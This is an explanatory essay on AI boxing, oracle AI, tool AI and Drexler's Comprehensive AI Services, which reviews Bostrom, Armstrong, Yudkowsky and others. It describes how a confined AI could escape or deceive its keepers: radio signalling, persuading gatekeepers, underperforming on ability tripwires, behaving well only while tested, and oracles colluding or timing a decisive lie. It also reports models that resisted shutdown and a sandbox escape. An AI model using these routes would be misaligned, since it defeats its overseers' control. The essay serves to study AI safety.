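# AI boxing, oracle AI and tool AI: making an AI safe by limiting what it can do

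## Controlling an AI by limiting it, and the sealed box

AI boxing, oracle AI and tool AI are proposals for making a very capable AI safe by limiting what it can do. A boxed AI runs inside a physical and software enclosure that leaves it only a few narrow links to the outside world. An oracle AI acts on the world only by answering questions. A tool AI computes and displays options, and a person decides which to act on. All three offer a developer some protection without first solving the harder problem of giving a machine good aims.

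The problem is hard because a developer can observe an AI's behavior but not its goals. Economists call a milder version of this the principal-agent problem. In a guide to the subject for the IEET, a technology think tank, John Danaher gives the example of a buyer who hires an agent to find a house. The buyer cannot tell how many houses the agent viewed, and the agent, who will never live there, mainly wants the fee. Companies address the same problem with managers by paying them in shares and overseeing their work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary of this debate, argues that developers face a new and much harder version of the problem with their own AI.

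An AI that behaves well in tests may still be unsafe. Suppose it has picked up an aim that its developers would object to, and it understands that they are testing it and will retrain it if they find out. Its best way to achieve that aim later is to behave well during the tests. An AI with the right aims would also pass, so passing is weakest as evidence of safety for the systems clever enough to worry the developers.

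Bostrom divides the remaining responses into capability control, which prevents harm by limiting what an AI can do, and motivation selection, which does so by shaping what it wants to do. A parent who locks the medicine cabinet is using capability control on a toddler, while teaching the child to leave the bottles alone is motivation selection. Bostrom says developers must put their controls in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human mind, because afterwards it may be too strong to restrain.

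Bostrom also distinguishes four types of AI, which the researcher Katja Grace goes through in the reading guide *Superintelligence 15*. An oracle only answers questions, and his modest example is the pocket calculator. A genie carries out one command and then waits for the next, as an industrial robot does. A sovereign pursues broad, long-range aims without waiting for commands; an automated trading system is a small, narrow example. A tool has no aim of its own; a spellchecker, for example, underlines a word and leaves the writer to decide whether to change it.

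Bostrom thinks these types could ultimately achieve much the same things, since each could more or less emulate the others. For example, an oracle could do most of a genie's work by supplying a good enough blueprint. The types differ in how much a person still decides along the way and in how easily a developer can confine them. An oracle is the easiest to confine because it needs few links to the world to answer questions.

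### The box

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) reviews ways of controlling an oracle, starting with physical isolation. The AI runs on its own hardware with no network connection. It receives only what its keepers give it and replies through a single output, such as a text screen. This prevents it from causing harm directly by copying itself to another machine, trading shares or sending instructions to a factory.

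A computer is hard to seal completely. Electrons moving through a processor can generate radio waves, which an AI might learn to use to signal nearby devices. Danaher suggests a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio, and then asks how many readers had thought of radio before he mentioned it. Unnoticed weak points like this are Bostrom's main worry about physical containment. He has no great objection to it, but he expects it to have such weak points, and he fears that a box that looks secure will make its builders careless.

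The box should also contain no manipulators, such as robot arms, which an oracle doesn't need. Armstrong and his co-authors would keep the AI's power supply out of its control as well. Under these restrictions, the AI cannot move anything in the physical world by itself, but it can still act through people. For example, an engineer might build a device from the AI's design, perhaps without understanding what the device is for.

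Resetting the AI deals with part of that danger. After each answer, the keepers return the AI to a stored earlier state, so it meets the next question with no memory of the last. Persuasion usually takes time, because a manipulator has to learn what the listener cares about, win some trust, and return to arguments that failed earlier. An AI that starts afresh every time can do little of this, and it will find it hard to spread a plan over many conversations. Resetting is inconvenient, since anyone with a follow-up question must supply the whole background again. The people outside the box also still remember earlier answers, and if they save one and later feed it back in, they may carry a message from one run of the AI to another. Resetting also doesn't protect against a single answer that is harmful on its own.

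The most elaborate proposal is to run the AI inside a simulated world that it believes is real. The AI cannot plan to escape if it doesn't know that anything exists outside the simulation. Its operators can also watch how it behaves when it thinks it is free, and any damage it does affects only simulated things.

Armstrong and his co-authors reject relying on this measure. It works only while the AI doesn't know it is in a simulation, and the people trying to keep it ignorant are assumed to be worse at reasoning than it is. Any glitch in the simulation is a clue, as is any question that makes more sense in our world than in the simulated one. Once the AI suspects the truth, it has reason to treat the simulation as a test to pass, and its keepers may go on trusting the results. Bostrom has a related idea, "anthropic capture", which requires only that the AI think it might be in a simulation.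 Such an AI may behave in whatever way it expects the simulators to reward, but its developers would then depend on its guesses about what the simulators like.

Armstrong and colleagues prefer simple, inert barriers to clever ones. A metal enclosure blocks radio whether or not the AI knows about it. A program that reads the AI's messages and stops the suspicious ones works by rules, which an intelligent AI can study or guess at until it finds a message that gets through. Leaving out a cable gives the AI no rules to study and the builders fewer parts to get wrong. Armstrong and colleagues therefore want physical measures in every case, whatever else a developer adds.

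They do not think physical measures are enough. Somebody still reads the output, and the box does not control what that person then does. A developer can restrict the output, even to a yes or no, but this also makes the AI less useful. Arbital's *Boxed AI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, treats finding a channel that is both safe and useful as the central difficulty of the approach.

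### Stunting, tripwires and rewards

Boxing changes an AI's surroundings, but developers can also stunt the AI itself by giving it slow hardware, little memory or limited information. Bostrom warns that too much stunting leaves them with an ordinary dumb program, while an AI stunted too little may find a way around its handicaps. The right amount lies between these extremes, and nobody knows how wide that range is.

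Restricting information can also fail because a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little. Danaher gives the example of an AI that can process only facts about the chemistry of peptides, the short chains of amino acids from which proteins are made. Even a dataset that looks this narrow to a person holds indirect evidence about the instruments that produced the measurements and the interests of the people who chose what to measure. Peptide chemistry also bears on other sciences in ways that chemists may not have worked out. And a sufficiently good reasoner can deduce some things without any data.

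Nobody can yet test how much a superintelligence would infer from peptide data. But in October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a comparison that bears on whether developers can remove one dangerous skill from a model and leave the rest. Its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the older Kimi K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. During that training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws in software, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot traced the skill partly to security material scattered through the general training data and partly to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

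Moonshot was about to publish the model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it. A developer that publishes weights gives up most of its power to monitor use or update safeguards later, as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) explains. So the company removed the cyber material from both stages of training and kept the general coding tasks.

It then tested the result on exploit tasks built from recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. A version of the model trained with the hacking material left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the version that Moonshot released solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The additional training therefore raised the score by about 57 percentage points, and removing the hacking material lowered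 it by less than 10.

Most of the gain presumably came from what Moonshot kept, since a model good enough at analysing code to repair it can also find where it will break. To push the score back towards 33%, the company would probably have had to reduce the programming ability that its customers want, which is a commercial version of Bostrom's dilemma. The result looks better when judged by Moonshot's aim, which was only to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability. The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Stunting did some good as a way of staying a step behind the most dangerous systems, but it fell far short of making a capable model harmless.

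A tripwire is a test or sensor that shuts an AI down when it crosses a set line. Danaher lists three kinds from Bostrom's chapter:

- Behavioural tripwires pick up attempts to get out, such as a radio signal from inside the box.
- Ability tripwires are regular examinations, and the developers stop the project if a skill passes a threshold or improves suspiciously fast.
- Content tripwires watch the AI's internal processing, for instance for a change in how it represents its own final goals.

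Developers can add what Grace, in *Superintelligence 13*, calls honey pots: tempting opportunities that they plant to see whether the AI takes them.

Tripwires work best on an AI that does not know where they are. An AI that does know may avoid them, and it can defeat an ability test by doing badly on purpose. Bostrom also worries that developers whose project keeps halting will grow impatient and may start to treat the alarm as the fault. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much an ability test depends on human judgement. Moonshot found that hacking skill had nearly tripled between one model and its successor, which is the kind of jump such a test is meant to catch. The company then had to decide what score was acceptable, and it settled on 81%.

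Bostrom also counts incentives as capability control, although they work through what the AI wants. In one version, the AI's only final goal is to collect reward tokens, which are strings of numbers. Its developers generate the tokens beforehand, store them somewhere safe, and will destroy them if the AI tries to seize them. The first token gives the AI 99% of the satisfaction it could ever have, and each later token gives 99% of what remains, so the next token is always worth 99 times as much as all the later ones combined.

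Now suppose that cooperating keeps the risk of losing the next token below 1%, while any misbehaviour raises it to at least 2%. The expected loss from that extra percentage point is about as large as the value of all later tokens combined, and the AI would get most of those by cooperating anyway, so long schemes are not worth the risk. This holds only if the AI trusts the people who hold the tokens. It might come to fear that they will make a mistake, or that someone less reliable will replace them, and take precautions that its developers would not like.

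### The gatekeeper

The gatekeeper is the person who talks to a boxed AI and could release it. Many people, when they first hear of this, feel sure they could do the job, since they need only keep saying no. In response, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a game. His 2002 post *AI-Box Experiments* describes it as a wager between two people in a private chat. One plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who may resolve beforehand never to give in. They talk for at least two hours, and if the gatekeeper hasn't released the AI by the end, the AI player pays them $10.

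Yudkowsky's rules barred the AI player from bribing the gatekeeper with anything of value in the real world. The gatekeeper had to release the AI voluntarily, so a trick did not count, as a later player explains in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Gatekeepers had to take part in the conversation and could not turn away from the screen until the time ran out.

Yudkowsky won his first two games. He later played three more for much larger stakes. By his own account, quoted in *RationalWiki*'s article *AI-box experiment*, he won one, lost the next two and then stopped. Another player, Justin Corwin, ran 26 games with no time limit against people he had approached himself. According to LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, both men persuaded their opponents to let them out in many of their games, but not all.

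The games show that a conversation can lead a determined person to open the box, but they prove little else. Yudkowsky has never published the text of his games, so outsiders cannot judge whether the winning arguments would work on a trained guard or only on someone who already took AI risk seriously. His opponents had sought him out, so they were not a representative sample, and five games are very few in any case. Both of his losses came when the gatekeepers had real money at stake. Two games cannot establish a pattern, but they fit the suspicion that people give in more easily when they have nothing to lose.

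Some of the differences, however, would make a real box harder to keep closed than the one in the game. The AI player was only human, had a couple of hours, and could not bribe the gatekeeper or trick them into a release. A superintelligence would have better arguments and would not be bound by the game's rules. On the other hand, a sensible developer would not let one person in a chat window open the box. It could require several people to agree, or build the box so that it cannot be opened from the keyboard. Those measures would remove the decision the game tests, which is one person's choice to release the AI, but a gatekeeper could still believe a false answer and act on it.

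### Pulling the plug

Some readers of Bostrom's book thought all this was excessive for a machine that people could switch off. The science writer Brian Clegg reviewed the book mostly favourably, but thought Bostrom had skipped the basic option of cutting the power by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station. The technology writer Kevin Kelly sees a familiar engineering problem. He argues that if people dislike what an AI decides, they will change its algorithms, as they have always corrected machines that made mistakes. He finds it hard to imagine engineers building an AI that nobody could alter, and cannot see what an AI would gain from being unalterable. Grace quotes both in the reading guide.

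One answer to Kelly's last point is that an AI with almost any aim has a reason to prevent its developers from rewriting it, because it would then stop pursuing that aim. It needs no survival instinct or resentment of its makers. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models in its experiments had prevented their own shutdown despite explicit instructions to allow it. The testers remained in control of the machines throughout, so the results don't show that an AI can defeat a power cut, but they are evidence against the idea that an engineer would have to build resistance in.

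With Clegg's power station, the difficulty is knowing when to act. People would switch off an AI if they saw something wrong, but they would see nothing wrong with one that behaves well until it is out of reach. By then it may be running on other machines where nobody thinks to look. Or it may have become so useful that switching it off would also shut down much else, and its owners would want very strong evidence before agreeing to that.

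The strength of these replies depends on how capable the AI is. An off switch looks weak against a superintelligence with time to prepare. But off switches, sealed rooms and well-placed tripwires are very useful against a system of roughly human ability, which makes mistakes and whose plans people can mostly follow. Arguments about superintelligence are therefore a poor reason to neglect these measures for weaker systems. The measures still need care, because software sandboxes have not always contained present-day models. Constantin mentions Kimi K3 as a case from August 2026.

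Grace compares capability control to slowing down AI research. Capability control helps in the short term while people look for a better solution, but somebody less careful may meanwhile build an AI without the limits. Grace also allows for a more hopeful outcome, in which a confined AI does enough useful work to help its developers reach a safer position. This requires that the developers can use what the AI tells them.

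## An AI that only answers questions

Developers would use a confined AI mainly by asking it questions, which makes it an oracle. The word "oracle" covers two designs. One is an agent whose aims may reach far beyond answering questions. Only the box limits it to answering, so it is safe for as long as the box holds. The other is a system that only answers questions because its only aim is accuracy. Its safety depends on whether its developers really gave it that aim and whether the aim is harmless.

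*Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that a very intelligent machine could not answer questions without having aims, though newcomers often imagine one that does. Almost every possible reply to a hard question is nonsense, and most of the rest are wrong, so a machine that regularly gives the right answer must be searching for it. Searching involves deciding what information to gather, which methods to try and when to give up on a line of thought. The machine has to rank these options by how likely they are to lead to a good answer. Yudkowsky calls that a goal, though he doesn't insist on the word.

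He thinks people overlook this because answering feels effortless. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice wanting anything. But the reply depended on a brain shaped by evolution, a carefully designed watch, the money to buy it and the skill to read it.

An AI with the goal of answering questions well has reasons to do other things, such as acquiring more data and computing power or getting people to ask it easier questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* describes an extreme case in which an oracle turns all the matter outside its box into computing hardware so that it can answer one question more reliably. Bostrom tells a similar story about an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

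Yudkowsky's argument is not enough to support these stories. A pocket calculator finds the one right answer among billions of wrong ones without trying to get more computing power. A chess program searches enormous numbers of moves, but only moves on the board. So an AI can search powerfully for answers without searching for ways to change the world. The argument is stronger when a question requires original research, because the AI must then plan a long series of steps, which may include acquiring resources. Some designers still hope to build an AI that has no goals, as the research organisation LawZero does with its Scientist AI.

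Yudkowsky accepts that somebody could build an oracle, but argues that "only answer questions" is very hard to state precisely. An order to have no other effect on the world is impossible to obey, since even a spinning hard drive exerts a slight gravitational pull on everything around it. The designers would have to specify which effects count, and an AI that understands the world differently from them may not count the same ones.

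### Answers as actions

Even a perfectly boxed oracle can affect the world through the people who read its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that at least one of the oracle's possible answers would eventually lead someone to release it, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward would then give that answer to any question. Nobody knows whether a real oracle would have such an answer available. Armstrong and O'Rourke make this worst-case assumption because a design that is safe under it should also be safe in easier cases.

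An oracle's answer can also do damage even if the oracle isn't trying to escape. If a trusted oracle predicts that a bank will fail, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it says the bank is sound, they leave their money there and the bank survives. Either forecast would come true, so an oracle designed only for accuracy has no basis for choosing between them, and some trivial feature of how it works may determine whether the bank fails.

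In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between predictions and problems. Events will eventually confirm or refute a prediction, such as how many measles cases there will be next year. A problem is a request for a way to achieve something, such as reducing the number of cases. Many methods would do that, some of them dreadful, and the person asking won't have listed everything the solution should leave alone. An oracle therefore needs a good grasp of human values to solve the problem well, but not to make the prediction.

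The paper recommends narrow questions whose answers people can check, and actions they can reverse if an answer turns out to be bad. Factoring a large number is a good task for an oracle because the factors are hard to find but easy to check by multiplying. Asking how a country should reform its economy is much riskier, because evidence of whether the answer was good takes years to arrive, other causes obscure it, and by then the reform has changed the country. An honest oracle's safety also depends on its users, who, as *Superintelligence 15* points out, may misuse it even when it works as intended.

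### Short answers and spot checks

An oracle has less room to manipulate people if its answers are short. One that can reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information per reply. A page of 3,000 characters, at 8 bits a character, contains 24,000 bits, so the oracle would need about 15,000 replies to send it. Because English is repetitive, the oracle could compress the text, but it might still need two to four thousand replies. Resetting the AI after each question would make it even harder to continue a message from one reply to the next.

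This limits what the oracle can send on its own initiative, but not what a determined user can extract. Someone could ask whether the first bit of a dangerous program is a 1, then ask about the next bit, and continue until they have the whole program.

Short answers can also have large effects. If a government has prepared two plans and will carry out whichever one the oracle recommends, a single bit decides what the government does. Bits measure how many options the oracle can choose among, not how much those options matter.

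Developers could also check a random sample of the answers. Suppose an oracle gives 100,000 answers, and developers check 1,000 of them and find no mistakes. If 0.3% of all the answers were wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes in the sample would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. The error rate is therefore probably below 0.3%, which still allows nearly 300 wrong answers.

The sample is good evidence about ordinary mistakes, which are spread throughout the answers. But if an oracle answers honestly 99,999 times and lies once, when the lie will be decisive, the sample had only a 1% chance of including the lie. The threat of punishment doesn't help much at those odds. To deter the lie, the penalty would have to be more than 99 times as large as the gain from an undetected lie, and an oracle that wins its release by lying may never face the penalty. Checking every important answer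 would be better, but people don't know how to check some of them, and an oracle that can tell which ones could limit its lies to those.

Comparing answers from several oracles may help when people cannot check the answers. If oracles that different teams built by different methods agree on a surprising answer, the most likely explanation is that it is true. This holds only if the oracles cannot coordinate, and cutting every connection between them doesn't guarantee that. Copies of the same model may all tell the same lie, because each can predict what the others will do.

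### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose an oracle that has no reason to influence its readers in the first place. Their counterfactual oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Each time it answers, there is a small chance of an "erasure", and the oracle doesn't know whether one will happen. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. If there is one, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits until the truth is known, and scores it. The reward is:

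R = I × S(F, o)

Here o is the oracle's answer, F is the true value, and S(F, o) is a score for accuracy. I is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 if there wasn't. S has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle gets the best average score by reporting its honest expectation. For forecasts of a number, S can be the negative squared error, −(F − o)².

A small experiment in the paper, with fictional companies, illustrates the formula. Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 if nobody heard a forecast. A public forecast influences investors and customers, and the profit becomes 70% of 6 plus 60% of the oracle's prediction.

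An ordinary oracle, rewarded for matching what actually happens, should predict 10.5. The profit is then 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, so the forecast is perfect, but it has also raised the profit by three-quarters. A counterfactual oracle gains nothing by predicting 10.5. If people read the forecast, its reward is zero whatever the company earns. If the forecast is erased before anyone can react to it, the profit is 6 and the oracle scores −(6 − 10.5)² = −20.25. It would score 0, the best possible result, by predicting 6.

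The same reasoning applies to an answer that would persuade its readers to open the box. The oracle gets no reward if they read it, and if nobody reads it, the answer is just a bad forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to make these forecasts for 26 companies. Its error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecast, but stayed above zero for public forecasts, as it should, because publishing a forecast changes the result. For example, when the network publicly predicts 6, the company makes 7.8. The network was far too simple to try to manipulate anyone, so the experiment illustrates the incentive but doesn't test whether the design would restrain a clever AI.

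Even if the incentive works, the design has serious limits. The oracle describes a world in which nobody has read its answer. If a city asks how many people a flood will kill next month, the answer may be an excellent reason to evacuate, but the number will no longer be accurate once the city does. The developers also must not respond to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question. The first oracle could foresee this and would then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, and that answer might well be self-fulfilling.

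The correct answer also has to become known when the oracle's answer is erased. If doctors ask whether a new treatment works, they must be prepared to test it without seeing the oracle's answer. This rules out many of the questions people would most like to ask, such as what would happen under a policy nobody intends to try. The automatic scoring system must also be secure, since the oracle could otherwise earn rewards by manipulating it.

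It is also difficult to train the oracle to pursue the reward that the formula describes. Training might instead produce an oracle that aims to be right whether or not anyone reads its answer. Both aims lead to the same answers on questions where a forecast cannot affect the outcome, so developers could not use good scores on those questions to determine which aim the oracle had learned. An oracle with the wrong aim would again favor a forecast like 10.5.

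Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, chooses from a list of answers that its developers believe are all harmless. It is designed to maximise only the reward for its current answer, so it has no incentive to build up a dangerous message over many questions. It can also help with judgements that are hard to score in isolation. For example, a funder looking for a promising research project could fund both the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

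People do read these answers, so the oracle may still gain from self-fulfilling ones. Longer answers are a problem too. Suppose the developers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. But the oracles might collude on halves that are dangerous only when combined, unless the developers can verify and reward one half before asking for the other.

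### The theorem machine

All these designs make an oracle safer by limiting what it can do, so they face the same difficulty that Arbital describes for boxing. A channel too narrow to manipulate people may also be too narrow to affect anything important. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* develops this point in a dialogue between Alice, who likes oracles, and Bob, who doubts them.

Alice begins with an AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon that can only radio back answers. Bob raises the problem of stray radio waves and says the AI could manipulate the people listening. Alice adds several layers of simulation, cuts the answers down to a few bits, and fixes when they arrive so that the AI cannot signal by replying early or late. She would then ask it which of two policies offers humanity a better way out of the danger from AI. Bob replies that an AI with bad aims will recommend the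 policy that suits those aims.

So Alice takes away the AI's choice of answer. People select a theorem in advance, and the AI tries to prove it from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics. A separate program checks the proof, outputs 1 if it is valid or 0 if it isn't, and is then destroyed with thermite. Nobody sees the proof, so the most the AI can do is withhold one. Bob agrees that this might work but says it is now useless.

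Alice suggests asking the AI whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. Bob doubts that the answer would protect anyone from a dangerous AI. He works at MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, and says its mathematicians struggle to think of the right theorems but hardly ever get stuck on whether a particular theorem is true.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the developers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

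Alice's machine would have output only a 1 in place of all this. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, explains that mathematicians had widely assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and now hope to learn new ideas from the proof. This will take time. Rubinstein's draft guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, already runs to 265 pages and leaves thirteen of the steps it depends on unproved. The thermite would have destroyed the proof, which is what interests mathematicians most, so the case supports Arbital on the value of a bare verdict.

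Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that people can verify an enormous AI-written proof without trusting the AI. The proof comes to about 250,000 pages, according to Forshaw (2026) in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran several independent checkers on an inert copy, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. The case doesn't show whether a boxed AI would be safe, because Claude was not in a box and Alpöge published the whole proof.

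But checkers have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's official checker accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of another famous conjecture because of a programming error. An outdated version of an independent checker accepted it too, because of an unrelated error (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI exploit such bugs without being told to. A superintelligence with bad aims might, and thermite would make the deception harder to discover. When somebody finds a bug today, others can recheck every published proof, but Alice's machine would leave no proof to recheck.

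People can also give a checker the wrong theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) presents a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it doesn't exclude zero. This wasn't a problem for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already vetted its statement in Lean's library. But just stating the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, currently takes more than 10,000 additional lines of code. Most questions about how to make AI safe have no exact mathematical statement.

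Bob still goes a little too far when he calls the machine useless. One of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is consistent. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the program and the proof about it under close human supervision. Few users will read that proof, but all benefit from knowing that it exists. A bare verdict would be similarly useful for any program whose correct behavior someone can define exactly, though this falls well short of the world-changing information sought on Arbital.

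Near the end of the dialogue, Alice asks whether the AI could suggest which theorems to prove. Bob objects that this would again give the AI a wide channel, which it might use to slip something dangerous into the design of future AIs. Mathematicians have accepted such a channel by studying Claude's proof for new ideas. Lean can confirm that the proof is valid, but not that the files are harmless to run. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine an earlier proof, 13 million lines long, he put it in a sandbox before trying to compile it.

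## AI as a tool or a set of services

An oracle is safe only if its box contains it or its aims are harmless. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asked why a general AI should have aims at all, in a critique of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). A reader reposted this part of the critique as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores each for distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The driver's choice does not affect the scores, so misleading the driver would not improve them. Karnofsky thought a general AI could handle any problem this way, by scoring the options and displaying the best one.

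In his account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool only reports it, along with its likely consequences and the other options that scored well. If more data would help, the tool reports that too, and a person decides whether to collect it. Programmers who can separate the calculation from the step that follows can leave out the instruction to act.

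A tool AI differs from both kinds of oracle because it has no aim that a box must contain or that its designers must get right. It may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. He knew Yudkowsky's argument that finding good answers already requires something like a goal, but he found it too vague to explain why ordinary software can find them without one.

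Calculating and acting are separate in today's language models, though in a form Karnofsky didn't describe. A model produces text, which may be a computer command. One product may show the command to a person while another runs it immediately, so the same model is a tool in the first and an agent in the second. Its developers can leave out the instruction to act. But Karnofsky also assumes they can see what the model is maximising, and they can't, because nobody wrote its calculation line by line.

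### Three replies

In 2012, Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky that the example of Google Maps made building a tool AI look too easy. Researchers took about 30 years to produce a program that can solve any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, and he argued that a tool that improved on such work would have to do original research and write its own code.

Showing people the result in a form they can evaluate is also hard. Drivers understand roads well enough to judge a suggested route, but a chess computer can justify a pawn move only with a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI proposed a DNA sequence for a protein to cure a cancer, biologists might be unable to confirm that the protein would fold as predicted.

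The tool therefore has to choose an explanation, and its designers have to define what makes one good. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and dies, so the prediction was correct and the disease is gone at no cost. If the designers reward good outcomes instead of accurate predictions, the program may do best by telling the patient a falsehood that leads to one. Either way, it has to predict how the user will react, which brings back the problem of manipulation.

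Yudkowsky's reply assumes that the program chooses its words for their effect on the reader. The best answer is in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), which proposes scoring a plan by how well it would work if the client adopted it, with no credit for getting it adopted. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if someone carries it out, and a plain description has a 20% chance of persuading the client, while an exaggerated one has a 90% chance. An adviser scored on expected results raises its score from 2 to 9 by exaggerating. An adviser scored Drexler's way gets 10 in both cases. This removes the reward for persuasion, but a client who can't check the plan still has to trust that it is worth 10. Drexler also expects that competition may favor systems whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons.

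Bostrom's objection applies even if the explanation is completely honest. A powerful search returns whichever plan scores best, even if it is one that nobody thought to rule out. For example, a route service might learn from the travel times of drivers who reach their destinations. A dangerous road may then look fast because drivers who crash on it are left out of the average. The service could recommend that road without having a goal of hurting anyone, because its scoring rule doesn't account for safety.

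This is dangerous only if the search is strong enough to find such gaps and people fail to notice them. Karnofsky answers that nothing happens until a person has looked at the plan, and that person can add the missing condition and search again. This works well for a route through town but badly for the protein, because people cannot evaluate that plan. Bostrom's objection is therefore strongest for plans of this kind, which are the ones that worried Yudkowsky.

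Armstrong makes a different argument in *Tools want to become agents*. When someone asks a tool for the best way to achieve a goal with the resources available, those resources include the AI itself, which may be cleverer than anyone else involved. For almost any goal, the best plan may be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues it. This need not be explicit in the plan, which might involve copying the tool's software into another machine, or getting people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its suggestions.

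Armstrong assumes that the search covers plans involving the tool itself, and that an agent would serve the goal better. The best answer comes from a commenter, who suggests asking for something finite and telling the tool to stop. An agent with a lasting goal would not stop, so creating one would break the instruction. Armstrong replies that a tool can suggest a plan and stop, as instructed, and the plan may still create an agent. That seems right, but somebody has to carry out the plan. The argument is a good reason to check whether a tool's advice would create an agent, and a weaker reason to think that tools will escape on their own.

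### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler applies the tool idea to AI development as a whole in a model he calls Comprehensive AI Services. Rohin Shah's 2019 review, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

Translation is Drexler's main example. The system takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. An excellent translator might need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology, so Drexler relies on the task to limit the system, whereas stunting would keep it ignorant. Training that rewards both quality and efficiency discourages any computation that doesn't improve the translation, such as planning to take over more computers.

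Many writers on AI risk have imagined an "intelligence explosion" in which an AI repeatedly rewrites its own code, becoming more intelligent and better at rewriting it each time. Drexler thinks ordinary research could produce the same acceleration without any system modifying itself. In 2019 researchers were already using programs to search for better network designs and training methods. Each program automates part of a researcher's job, and the improved components go into the next generation of programs, so AI can improve faster and faster. A finished product such as a translator doesn't need to contain the software that built it, and because it stays the same, its developers can test it thoroughly before release.

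One of the services is creating new services. If a hospital has a task that no existing system can do, it asks for a new one. The whole collection can therefore do whatever a single general AI could, which is why Drexler calls it comprehensive.

This model includes agents as products, so a company can order a self-driving car in the same way as a translator. Drexler denies that progress needs an agent with long-range aims at its center. He sees little practical value in building one, but he expects that people will do so unless somebody prevents it, because so many want to. Services would also make such an agent easier to build. He hopes that by the time one exists, other services could help to contain it, and that separately built systems would review and attack one another's work.

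Shah expected services to arrive first, but he expected a unified agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. He based this on computer vision and language processing, where a single network trained on the whole task had beaten systems that engineers assembled from parts.

Drexler wants people to use very capable services to build defences before dangerous agents appear. In the comments on the review, Wei Dai objected that somebody could combine the same services into an agent as soon as they existed. Dai also asked what a time limit protects against, since a planning service might produce a plan to cure cancer on time and within budget, and the plan might still involve human extinction. Shah answered that the danger would then be in the plan rather than the service, and he thought people could deal with it more easily there, though he admitted that he couldn't really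 say why. His answer also depends on somebody reading the plan, and Dai was imagining a developer in a hurry who sends it straight to a machine.

Drexler accepts part of this. He says there is no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that connected services might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed.

### The forecast after language models

Drexler revisited his report in 2023, after the success of large language models. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thought his main idea held up, because developers were still adapting general models to particular roles, and because language models were already helping to train other language models without any of them rewriting itself. But he conceded that such broad models weakened his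 claim that a general agent would be very complicated to build. General agents seemed closer than he had expected, and he thought people would probably develop them.

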